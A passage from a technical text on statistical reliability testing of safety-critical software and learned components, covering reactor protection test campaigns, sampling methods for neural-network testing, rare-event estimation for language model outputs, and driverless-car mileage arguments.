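Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that applies to many learned components. Their testing times assume a system that has to react ten times a second. If a system instead receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because slow systems usually need longer for each input, and because somebody has to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the test.

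The first of these reservations hardly applies to the illustrative detector. At 50 demands a year, its yard would take 60 years to produce 2,995 demands, but a computer that takes a tenth of a second per recording could process 2,995 recordings in five minutes. At the same speed, the 29,956 recordings for a claim of 0.0001 would take 50 minutes, and a thousand computers could process three billion in three and a half days.

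Recordings are harder to obtain. Even a hundred similar yards pooling their recordings would need seven months to collect 2,995 real demands and six years to collect 29,956. Longer campaigns need staged or simulated demands, and the reliability of their results depends on how closely those demands match real ones.

Someone also has to judge the answers. At ten seconds each, 2,995 answers take a day and 29,956 take 83 hours, but three billion would take about 5,000 people a year. With a detector, once a reviewer has marked where the person is in a recording, a program can check any later version's output against the mark, provided that nobody has trained the detector on that recording. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so someone has to judge each new version's answers again.

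Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view of conventional software in 2011. They wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the remaining doubt was whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted completely. Such doubt sets a lower limit on the pfd that an assessor can expect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the yard simulator omits a condition that makes up 1% of real demands and in which the detector always fails. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the expected pfd, whether the test has three thousand simulated demands or three billion.

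## Running a full test campaign: reactor control software

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), a report for the NRC, describes what is probably the most complete published test campaign made for a PRA. All the demands were simulated. Brookhaven National Laboratory derived 10,000 accident scenarios from a reactor's PRA, and Idaho National Laboratory ran them on the reactor's own control software.

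The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho irradiates samples of fuel and other materials. Six of its test positions have their own loops of pressurised water, and a loop operating control system (LOCS) controls each loop. The LOCS keeps the flow, temperature and pressure within the range the experiment needs. It also trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically) if the flow or pressure falls too low or the temperature rises too high. The trip matters because the reactor's power rises when water in the loop turns to steam or leaks away. The campaign tested the trip function for one loop.

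### From the PRA to a profile

In the reactor's PRA, a fault tree lists the ways a fault in this loop can start such a rise in power. Brookhaven took the 200 most frequent cutsets, which account for 99% of the estimated 0.97 accidents a year, and drew 10,000 samples from them in proportion to their frequencies. For example, a plugged flow element that cuts off cooling to the loop's heat exchanger has a frequency of 0.186 a year, so about 19% of the samples should begin with it.

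Leaving out 1% was probably harmless here, because the omitted accidents would push the same few readings past the same thresholds. It could be harmful for other components, because an untested 1% of demands can add up to 0.01 to the pfd, as with the untested PIN entries at the gate. That is a hundred times the campaign's target of 10⁻⁴. Testers of a learned component have no good reason to assume that the omitted demands resemble the tested ones.

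A cutset may state that a pump failed without stating how. Brookhaven therefore wrote thirteen "probabilistic failure process models", each of which turns a failure in the PRA into a physical event with a randomly drawn size or speed. These are five of them:

| Failure | Quantity drawn at random | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger loses its cooling | time until heat transfer stops | 0 to 1,670 s |
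| Pump loses power | multiplier on its usual run-down time | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Pump seizes | time to standstill | 0.001 to 2.04 s |
| Strainer plugs | flow area left open | 0 to 0.59 cm² |
| Temperature control valve closes | closing time | 15 to 45 s |

The team treated every value in a range as equally likely, which it calls a simplification. Some limits come from physics and others from judgement. The limit of 1,670 seconds corresponds to the slowest loss of cooling that still requires a trip within half an hour. The team assumes an operator would have stepped in by then.

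May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, insist that a plant model produce each input as often as it would occur in the plant. The Idaho profile does not always do this. In the PRA, the strainer accounts for about 97% of plugging cases, but the sampling script spread them equally over three locations. The script also made pump seizures roughly as common as pump trips, although the team expects trips to be much more common. These choices would matter more if the LOCS had failed in some types of accident and not in others.

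An analyst could derive scenarios for the illustrative cart in the same way, starting from the events that bring people into its path. The process models would be much harder to write. Engineers can state the shortest and longest times a valve takes to close, but nobody has comparable limits for how a person in a factory yard may look on camera.

### From scenarios to sensor signals

Brookhaven fed each sample into RELAP5, a program that calculates flow, pressure and temperature in reactor piping. Four personal computers finished the 10,000 simulations in a few days. Each simulation produced a complete history of the sensor readings, which is the trajectory the NRC had asked for in its 2013 study.

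Idaho had built the model to study large pipe breaks, and it did not include the secondary cooling circuit. But about 80% of the accident frequency comes from failures that stop the heat exchanger from cooling the loop. The team approximated all of these by steadily reducing the heat transfer to zero, and it approximated a loss of pressure control as a small pipe break.

The scenarios leave out large breaks because these can damage the core before the LOCS, which takes up to 0.3 seconds to respond, can act. The reactor's separate protection system has to handle them. The cart's analyst should give the same treatment to people who step out too close for any detector to help.

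These approximations are tolerable for a trip function that compares a few readings with fixed thresholds. Suppose the simulated water reaches the 510 °F limit in 400 seconds and the real water would take 500. The LOCS still has to trip at 510 °F, so the simulation error changes when the demand occurs but hardly changes how hard it is to handle.

Nobody can list every way in which a simulated picture must match a real one. A rendering program may make fog too even or coats too clean, and a detector may respond to such differences even if a person would overlook them. The simulated demands could then be easier or harder than real ones. Similarly, if one language model plays the customers in a test of another, its messages may be clearer and more patient than those of real customers with a billing problem.

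Testers can check a simulator by running the component on real demands and on simulated copies of them, but the check is weak if there are few real demands. A detector with a real pfd of 0.005 would pass 300 real demands without a failure 22% of the time, and the comparison would then miss a simulator that wrongly showed no failures.

### The test rig and the criterion for success

Idaho connected a personal computer to a development copy of the LOCS, which ran the same software configuration as the reactor. The computer replayed each history as 14 electrical signals and updated them every tenth of a second. Scenarios lasted from about ten seconds to half an hour. The testers held the rest of the LOCS's 235 inputs at dummy values that could not cause a trip. Chu and colleagues concede that this may have affected the system's internal state.

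The team could work out from the input file when each trip was due. A trip was acceptable from the first record beyond a threshold until half a second after the third such record in a row. The window allowed for three records because the LOCS reads its inputs every 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, out of step with the test computer, and may miss one or two.

The team based the half-second limit on the speed of the two machines because it had no engineering analysis of how quickly the reactor must trip. The design requirements allow 0.78 seconds for low pressure and 1.13 seconds for low flow and high temperature. A trip could therefore count as late in the test and still meet the requirements.

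The illustrative detector could also go through this stage. The simulator's file records where the person was placed, so a program could check the detector's reports without a reviewer. However, feeding stored pictures directly into the network would leave the lens, the exposure control and any camera delay out of the test. For a language model, the corresponding file would contain the conversation but not a verdict on the answers.

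### How the team judged the discrepancies

Idaho ran the 10,000 scenarios twice because the first run produced so many unexplained results. In the first run, the testers added artificial noise to the signals and assumed that the LOCS always took 0.3 seconds per cycle. For the second run, they removed the noise, recalibrated the equipment, and added a "heartbeat" signal that showed how quickly the LOCS responded.

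| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Trips earlier than expected | 964 | 16 |
| Trips later than expected | 27 | 45 |
| Suspected failures to trip | 1 | 0 |

The suspected failure to trip did not recur when the testers repeated the scenario, and they attributed it to the test equipment. Idaho then measured how inaccurate the analog modules that carry the signals were. After it corrected the inputs for these errors, all 61 discrepancies from the second run disappeared. A small error in a reading can noticeably change the time of a trip when the reading changes slowly. If a signal rises towards its threshold by 0.001 milliamps a second, a module that reads 0.002 milliamps low delays the trip by two seconds.

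The team counted no failures, and the result depends heavily on that judgement. With the team's uniform prior, 10,000 successes give an average pfd of 1/10,002, or about 0.0001. Counting the 45 late trips as failures would raise the average to 46/10,002, or about 0.0046. Counting only the suspected failure from the first run would double it to about 0.0002.

The explanation is plausible for the late trips, especially because the criterion was stricter than the design requirements. But the signal passed through modules of both the test computer and the LOCS, and the LOCS also uses its own input modules at the reactor. Any delay from the LOCS modules is therefore a delay in the system under test. It would be better to show that the delay is short enough to be safe, which requires the missing engineering analysis.

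Excusing a discrepancy is riskier with a learned component. A threshold comparison changes its answer only if the corrected reading falls on the other side of the threshold, so rerunning it with the corrected input tests the explanation. A detector may change its answer after almost any small change to a picture. If it misses a person but finds them after testers correct the picture for a dirty lens, the dirt may have caused the miss, or the detector may get that picture right only by luck. Testers should decide before the campaign what evidence will excuse a failure, and count all other failures.

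### What the estimate covers

The LOCS had a reliability goal of 10⁻⁴, and the team ran 10,000 tests because that many successes bring the average pfd down to this value. Under the same prior, there is still a 37% chance that the pfd is above 10⁻⁴, and the 95% upper limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The second run used the same accidents as the first, so the campaign has 10,000 sampled demands, not 20,000.

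The estimate covers only cases where the LOCS fails to trip the reactor when it should. It excludes unnecessary trips and assumes that the reactor starts at full power. Chu and colleagues also point out that other equipment may be out of order during an accident, even if it did not help cause the accident, and that this could lead the software through different logic. They recommend sampling such conditions but did not do so.

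They state that the tests cover every type of failure inside the LOCS, including hardware failures, but the tests probably did not sample processor failures. The same PRA estimates a 0.0072 probability of hardware failure for the LOCS's protection function, with 42% of that coming from a shared failure of its processors. If each test had been an independent sample of the hardware's condition, about 30 of the 10,000 should have failed because of the processors alone. None did, presumably because processors fail over months of service, while the rig kept using a set that worked.

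The campaign's figure is therefore best read as the probability that the software, running on working hardware, fails to trip the reactor. The PRA still needs its separate hardware figure, and adding 0.0001 to 0.0072 raises the total by about 1.4%. Software and hardware figures also need to be kept separate for a learned component, because processing ten thousand pictures in an afternoon provides almost no evidence about the computer's failure rate over a year.

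### The protection system at Sizewell B

British engineers had planned a similar campaign 25 years earlier. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme for the computer-based system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. Testers were to run a representative set of the equipment in the second half of 1992, on a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the system had to reach a pfd of 10⁻³. The much stricter 10⁻⁷ reported for Sizewell B in the previous section presumably applies to all of the reactor's protection together.

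Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the system underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support the 10⁻³ claim. If none fails, 5,000 demands support the claim at 99.3% confidence. They say reactor protection is easy to test both because of the reset between demands and because every simulated accident should end in a trip, which makes the right answer easy to determine.

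The illustrative detector can satisfy both conditions if it keeps no memory between demands and every test contains a person in the cart's path. A language model can satisfy the first condition if each conversation starts fresh, but it seldom satisfies the second, because the right answer differs between conversations.

In British practice, the tests supplement other evidence. Kuball (2024) describes two "legs" of an assessment. The first examines how the manufacturer developed the product, and the second consists of independent confidence-building measures, which can include statistical testing. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a reactor case in which the licensing process relied on qualitative arguments and the utility also volunteered a statistical demonstration of 10⁻³. For a learned component, the assessment would have to rely more on the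 second leg.

### Testing states in place of histories

The campaigns in Idaho and at Sizewell B used black-box testing, which ignores how the program works inside. In *Development of Software Test-based Reliability Assessment Method*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied white-box testing, which uses that knowledge, to the software of a Korean reactor protection system and tried to test every case that could matter.

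Their method relies on the fact that an industrial controller repeats a short cycle in which it reads the inputs, executes the program and updates the outputs. The result of one cycle depends only on the inputs and on what the controller has stored in memory, so testers can put a state directly into memory and run a single cycle without replaying the minutes that led up to that state.

The team tested one of the system's 19 trip functions, which shuts down the reactor when the coolant pressure falls too low. The number of relevant cases is limited for three reasons:

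- **The readings come in steps.** The controller converts the pressure range of 0 to 3,000 psi into whole numbers from 0 to 30,000, so one step is a tenth of a psi.
- **The first reading below the threshold can't be far below it.** The team simulated pipe breaks of several sizes. Even in the worst one, the pressure fell by at most 51 steps below the threshold in one interval of 100 milliseconds.
- **The stored variables have few relevant values.** The team read the program's logic and specifications to find which values of its timers, counters and settings could occur together with a demand for a trip.

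Combining the possibilities gave 705,892,684 cases. The team ran them on software that imitates the controller's processor instruction by instruction. Every case produced a trip signal, and the test took 76 hours on sixteen processors.

The failure probability then follows without the binomial formula. The team gives each case a probability of occurring in use and assumes that every case not yet tested will fail. After the tests have covered a set of cases $T$ without a failure,

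$$\text{pfd} \le 1 - \sum_{i \in T} P(i)$$

Testing the most probable cases first lowers this limit fastest. Lee and colleagues report that it falls below 10⁻⁴ after 75,406 "test sets" and below 10⁻⁵ after 246,554. Each set must stand for more than one case, presumably several hundred, because the first set in their results has a printed probability of 0.000154 but lowers the limit by 0.061.

Black-box testing would need about 300,000 failure-free histories to support the same 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, and some sampling uncertainty would remain. The white-box limit has no sampling uncertainty, but it depends on the case probabilities and the imitation of the processor being accurate. It also covers less, since Lee and colleagues exclude errors in the operating system and hardware, mistaken operator inputs, and noise in the sensors and signal lines. Idaho's 61 discrepancies came from analog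 modules and would not have appeared in such a test. Every case called for a trip, so a program that always tripped would also have passed, and unnecessary trips require a separate test.

The method has no practical equivalent for a large network. A detector that treats each picture separately has no stored state to enumerate, but the number of possible 640 by 480 pixel colour pictures has more than two million digits. A language model's stored state grows with the conversation, and a vocabulary of 50,000 entries allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of only a hundred entries. A tester also cannot discard most of these inputs by reading the logic, as the Korean team did when it reduced 30,000 pressure values to about fifty.

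White-box testing remains useful for the ordinary code around a network. The program that turns the illustrative detector's reports into a brake command may have only a few inputs, such as whether there is a report, the obstacle's distance and the cart's speed. Testers could check every combination in an afternoon and reserve the simulated and recorded demands for the detector.

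## Getting more information from each test

Several methods aim to support the same claim with fewer tests than the binomial formula requires. They do this by using extra knowledge, such as which conditions are hard for the component or how close it came to failing. If that knowledge is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, often without any sign of it in the results.

### Testing hard conditions more often

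In the illustrative cart's foggy yard, most of the detector's failures happen in fog, but only one random demand in twenty does. Stratified sampling lets the testers run more tests in fog without distorting the result. They divide the demands into classes, choose a number of tests for each class, and weight each class's observed failure rate by its share of actual use:

$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} = \sum_j W_j\,\frac{f_j}{n_j}$$

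Here $W_j$ is the share of demands in class $j$, $n_j$ the number of tests and $f_j$ the number of failures. If $p_j$ is the true pfd in class $j$, the variance of the estimate is the sum of $W_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)/n_j$. For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when $n_j$ is proportional to $W_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. The table compares this allocation of 10,000 tests with random sampling.

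| Condition | Share of demands | pfd | Random tests | Failures expected | Best allocation | Failures expected | Weight of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 7,000 | 0.7 | 3,522 | 0.4 | 1.99 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 3,975 | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| Fog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 500 | 5.0 | 2,503 | 25.0 | 0.20 |

The best allocation lowers the standard error from 0.00029 to 0.00020, so about 4,800 tests allocated this way are as precise as 10,000 random ones. The gain is modest even though the campaign produces more than three times as many failures, because most of them occur in fog, where each has only a fifth of the weight of an ordinary failure.

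The gain is much larger when nearly all failures fall in one rare class that testers can recognise. If the detector failed only in dense fog, which makes up 1% of demands, and had a pfd of 0.04 there, testing in dense fog alone would cut the number of tests needed about a hundredfold. But testers would already have to know that the detector never fails elsewhere.

The best allocation also depends on the class pfds, which the tests are meant to estimate. A small pilot campaign can supply rough values, but a bad guess can greatly increase the number of tests needed. A tester who ran 90% of the tests in fog and split the rest evenly between night and daylight would need almost three times as many tests as with random sampling.

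This allocation does not strengthen a claim based on failure-free tests. Suppose the detector passes 2,995 tests, divided as in the table. About 1,055 of them are in daylight, and a detector that fails there with probability 0.0028 would pass them all 5% of the time. Daylight makes up 70% of demands, so the 95% bound on the overall pfd is 0.7 × 0.0028, or about 0.002, which is twice the bound from 2,995 random demands. If the testers have no evidence about which conditions produce the failures, testing in the natural proportions gives the lowest bound.

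When no test fails, Haensel and colleagues also estimate the pfd class by class, as $1/(2+t_i)$ after $t_i$ successes, and weight the estimates by the profile. This assumes a uniform prior for each class, with an average pfd of one half, so the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the demands. For 2,995 successes in natural proportions, the estimate is 0.00033 with one class, 0.0010 with the cart's three, and 0.016 with fifty equal classes. An analyst who uses many classes needs a better prior for each.

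### When the weights are wrong

The weights matter most when a class completely determines the outcome. In the cart's first yard, the detector missed everyone after dark in heavy rain and nobody else. One test in each class would reveal this. The estimated pfd would then equal the weight of the dark, rainy class, and all its uncertainty would come from the profile.

Suppose fog accounts for 10% of demands in the foggy yard, not 5%, and daylight for 5 percentage points less than assumed. The true pfd is then 0.0013, but the testers still calculate about 0.0008. More tests only shrink the standard error around the wrong value. After 100,000 tests, the error from the weights is about eight times the standard error. Demands drawn at random from actual use need no weights, so they avoid this error.

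Importance sampling extends the idea from classes to individual inputs. The tester draws inputs from a test distribution $Q$ that favours likely failures, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test:

$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Zhao mentions this as a way to find faults and estimate reliability in one campaign. For the estimate to be unbiased, $Q$ must assign nonzero probability to every input that can occur in use and cause a failure.

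Even then, the estimate can be misleading, because it is right on average over many campaigns but the tester usually runs only one. Suppose only 1% of the cart's tests are in daylight. Each daylight failure has a weight of 70, but a campaign of 1,000 tests has only ten daylight tests and about one chance in a thousand of seeing a daylight failure. In about 999 campaigns out of 1,000, the estimate therefore leaves out daylight's contribution of 0.00007, and in the remaining one, a single failure adds 0.07.

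### Choosing tests by the network's own signals

Instruments can measure some of what makes a picture hard to classify, such as fog, but not all of it. The classifier's confidence in each answer is one clue to a picture's difficulty. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) used this confidence to divide unlabelled pictures into three groups. They gave 20% of the tests to the 80% of pictures with the highest confidence, 40% to the next 10%, and 40% to the lowest 10%.

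On handwritten digits, the variance of this method's estimate was between a fifth and two fifths of that from random sampling. When the labels of two digits were swapped in the training data, so that the network learned, for example, to read an 8 as a 0, the variance rose to about three to four times that of random sampling. The network now made errors with high confidence, and each failure in the high-confidence class counted fourfold because that class had 80% of the pictures but only 20% of the tests.

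Their preferred method selects pictures whose activations, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole unlabelled collection. The tester starts with 30 random pictures, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that gives the closest match. In twenty experiments with up to 180 labels, the variance of the estimate was 0.38 to 0.71 times that of random sampling, so the method needed roughly half as many labels for the same precision. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate network, which was right 98.7% of the time.

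Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, instead looked for failures and corrected for the search. Their method, DeepEST, picks four tests in five by following signs of trouble, such as low confidence or activations far from those in training. It picks the rest at random. If the $k$th test fails, the estimator divides the failure by $q_k$, the probability with which the method chose that picture:

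$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\text{failures found so far} + \frac{y_k}{q_k}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures in the collection, and $y_k$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The final estimate is the average of the $z_k$. Guerriero and colleagues compared versions of DeepEST against random sampling and the activation method, using 200 tests on each of five networks and repeating every experiment 30 times. Precision in the table is relative to random sampling, so a value of 2 means that the method would need half as many tests as random sampling for the same precision.

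| Network's task | Failures in 10,000 pictures | Found at random | Found by confidence | Precision, activation method | Precision, DeepEST with confidence | Precision, DeepEST with confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Digits, second network | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| Ten kinds of object, first network | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
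| Ten kinds of object, second network | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| A hundred kinds of object | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The version that used only confidence found by far the most failures but was less precise than random sampling on all five networks. Finding many failures doesn't help the estimate much if the few confident mistakes have very large weights. The version that also used distance from the training data was more precise than random sampling on three networks and less precise on two. Ratios from 30 repetitions are rough, but the halving that Li and colleagues reported appeared on only one of the five networks.

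Later work has not found a single best technique either. *DeepSample* (2024) compares a family of sampling methods. It recommends stratified random sampling for checking a network against a release criterion, and DeepEST for teams that also want failures to retrain on. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models that work on code, again with 200 tests.

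These experiments provide little evidence about small failure probabilities. The five networks in the table failed on between 1% and 30% of pictures, and a method that reduces the number of labels needed at 1% might not do so at 0.01%. The methods also reduce only the number of labels, not the number of recordings, since they choose from recordings that already exist. Needing fewer labels is valuable in Li and colleagues' hospital example, where labelling a picture may require a biopsy. It matters less for the illustrative cart, where recordings are scarcer than labels.

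### Dividing the input space into cells

Another way to save labels is to let each label support many tests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced the cell model that Dong and colleagues applied to the toy problem with 250 × 250 cells. It combines the share $\lambda_i$ of cell $i$ that the classifier gets wrong with the probability $W_i$ that a demand falls there:

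$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i W_i\,\lambda_i$$

Each cell should be small enough that one label is correct for every test inside it. If a cell has no labelled example, its label comes from the classifier's own majority vote.

The test error, the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong, is a check on this estimate. If the collected data represent actual use, as the model assumes, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so the two estimates should agree.

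| Data | Test error | Cell model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problem set by Siemens Mobility | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0235 | 0.0365 |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR10) | 0.0853 | 0.2344 |

For the sparse points, the cell model's estimate is about a tenth of the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of classifiers trained on points in a plane, whose answers rarely change when the input changes slightly. But a wrong answer can also persist under small changes, and the majority vote misses such errors in cells without a labelled example. With sparse data, most of the 62,500 cells presumably have none.

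A reader could not detect the problem from the confidence bound. Zhao and colleagues report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0083 for the sparse points, almost the same as the estimate. They appear to have added 1.96 times the reported variance, although their formula calls for its square root. With the square root, the bound would be 0.016, still only a fifth of the test error.

The variance is probably too small as well, because the method treats the errors in different cells as independent. It estimates the profile by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. In the toy problem, each bump had a width parameter of 0.2 and each cell was 0.004 wide. Neighbouring cells therefore have nearly the same error in $W_i$, and these errors don't cancel out as independent errors would.

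For pictures, the estimates err in the other direction. The method makes random changes to each picture's pixels and assumes that all small changes are equally likely in use. The high estimate for the colour pictures therefore includes failures on patterns of noise that a camera might never produce. In later experiments on the same kind of pictures, Dong and colleagues trained a second network to resist small changes. Its estimated failure probability was lower, so a buyer who relied on the cell model would choose it, although its error on unaltered test pictures was nearly twice as high (0.163 against 0.085).

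Their study of a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs gave a more sensible result. Training for robustness lowered the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which could reduce reliability according to the model.

### Does a cell have one true label?

The cell model needs a distance within which the correct label never changes. Zhao and colleagues estimate it as the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. In the toy problem this distance was 0.0040, so they made the cells 0.004 wide. The estimate depends on how much data they have, because adding examples can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. They accept that the estimate needs revision as data accumulate, and each reduction requires more cells.

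Real pictures with different labels usually lie further apart, so the assumption is plausible for pictures of a cat and a lorry, but it fails for the illustrative detector in fog. Suppose a person in a grey coat differs from the fog behind them by only 2% of the brightness range. Removing the person then changes no pixel by more than 2%. For the underwater robot's pictures, Dong and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by 0.06, which is 6% if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A cell of that size would contain the pictures with and without the person. If the cell's label were "no person", the method would count a missed pedestrian as a correct answer.

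The profile is just as hard to estimate. In the best case, the typical error of a kernel density estimate falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of data points and $d$ the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions. Dong and colleagues compress the underwater pictures to eight dimensions, where it takes 64 times as much, and CIFAR10 to sixteen, where it takes about 1,000 times as much.

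To avoid testing every cell, Dong and colleagues test the region around each picture in a random sample of the collected pictures, then average the results, weighted by the estimated density. This seems to count the profile twice if the pictures already come from actual use. Suppose 90% of the pictures show clear weather and 10% show fog, and both kinds take up equal room in the compressed space. Random selection picks nine clear pictures for every foggy one, and the weights multiply this ratio by nine again, so fog's share of the average falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The weights are right only if the collection covers the compressed space evenly.

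Zhao still recommends measuring local robustness as part of a reliability assessment for language models, to capture the effect of rewording a task, but says that validating the combined approach is an open research problem. For the cart, testers could make small, realistic changes to the recordings, such as a slightly different exposure, to see how easily a correct answer becomes wrong. The number of independent demands would still be the number of original recordings.

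### Calculating the probability of a rare answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying these gives the exact probability of any particular answer to a given prompt. This makes importance sampling more practical for answers than for camera pictures. The tester draws answers $y$ from a second model that fails more often, and knows the weight of each answer because both models supply its probability, $p(y)$ for the original and $q(y)$ for the second:

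$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, estimating that probability to within about 10% takes 100 million ordinary samples. Sampling instead from an ideal second model, which fails half the time and produces the different dangerous answers in the same proportions as the original, would take about 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of sampling to estimate the risk of individual queries.

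A real second model may hardly ever produce some of the answers that count as failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how those answers then get extremely large weights and how the estimate can collapse even though the tester sees plenty of other failures, as in the cart's daylight problem.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It generates many answers in parallel from the original model and pauses at intervals to move the sampling budget towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, for small and large models. The method needs some way to recognise promising partial answers, so it would help little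 with failures that give no early sign.

All three approaches concern only the answers, so a risk assessment still needs the profile of prompts. The failure criterion must also let a program or a judge recognise every dangerous answer, whatever its wording.

### Estimating what no test has shown

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two families of methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a small model produce a specified rare output. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that favour the output. The other runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations and extrapolates to estimate the probability of activations that would produce the output.

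In one set of results, the two importance-sampling methods had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3 over eight kinds of input. The two extrapolation methods scored 3.8 and 5.8, and a baseline that always gave the same probability scored 6.5. Judging by their size, the scores are probably squared errors in the natural logarithm of the probability. If so, the best method was typically wrong by a factor of more than four.

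A newer comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found weaknesses in both families. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and so estimates zero. Extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate the probability because extreme activations are more common than the fitted distribution predicts. In a risk assessment, the zero estimate is more dangerous because it removes the failure from the calculation.

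The paper proposes splitting the rare event into a series of less rare steps. Each step measures how often the component comes closer to failing, given that it has already come as close as the previous step. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps with a probability of one in ten each, so a thousand samples per step make 6,000 samples. The method requires a score that rises as the component gets closer to failing. Zhao and colleagues used a similar technique inside their picture cells.

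### Forecasting from the tail of a sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates across queries. For each test query, the tester finds the probability that the model produces a particular unwanted output, even if it is far too small to observe by sampling. The largest of these probabilities then show how the risk grows towards the worst queries. In a Gumbel tail, the form that the paper favours, the share of queries with a probability above $\tau$ is approximately

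$$S(\tau) \approx C\,(-\ln \tau)^{\alpha}$$

where the tester fits $C$ and $\alpha$ to the largest values in the sample. Suppose that in 10,000 test queries to a customer-support model, one in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁹ of revealing another customer's details, one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁶, and one in 10,000 above 10⁻⁴. The values of $-\ln\tau$ are 20.7, 13.8 and 9.2, each a third lower than the one before. If the pattern continues, one query in 100,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and one in a million above 1.7%. In a million real queries, the chance of meeting at least one above 1.7% is then $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or 63%.

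The forecast is sensitive to the fit. If the one-in-100 value were 10⁻⁸, a line through it and the one-in-1,000 value would give a one-in-a-million value of 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

The paper reports that such forecasts could predict how many queries would exceed the threshold in larger samples, for behaviours where no query exceeded it during evaluation. Forecasts that assumed a log-normal tail, a common alternative, moderately underestimated the extremes and severely underestimated the frequency of bad queries. These tests used the probabilities of specific outputs or keywords, which are easier to calculate than the probability of bad advice in any wording.

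The method also needs the probability of failure to rise gradually across queries. The PIN check at the access gate always refused Michael and never refused the other authorised users, so a sample without him would have shown no trend leading to him.

The illustrative detector gives a graded result, the time it takes to report a person. Suppose 3,000 tests with a deadline of 1.5 seconds produce no late report. The report took longer than 0.6 seconds in 300 tests, longer than 0.8 in 30 and longer than 1.0 in 3. The number falls by a factor of ten with each extra 0.2 seconds, so if this trend continues to 1.5 seconds, about three demands in a million will produce a late report. The binomial method gives only an upper bound of 0.001 from the same tests.

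But suppose that on one demand in 5,000 the person's coat matches the fog and the detector never reports them. The pfd is then at least 0.0002, more than sixty times the forecast. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 tests include no such person, and in that case the recorded times would not reveal the problem. The binomial bound allows for this case because it doesn't depend on the times.

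## Failure rates measured for automated vehicles and language models

An operator with a long enough record of use can count rare failures directly and has less need to forecast them from the tail of a sample. Driverless taxis probably have the longest record of any safety-critical system that relies on learned components. Language models handle far more requests, but people check few of the answers, so their failure rates below come from test sets.

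### The 275-million-mile argument

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. This follows from the Poisson bound for zero failures, since 3.0 divided by 275 million miles is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. As with any zero-failure test, a safe car could easily fail. At a fifth of the human fatality rate, it would have a 55% chance of covering the distance without a death.

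### Crash rates over 271 million miles

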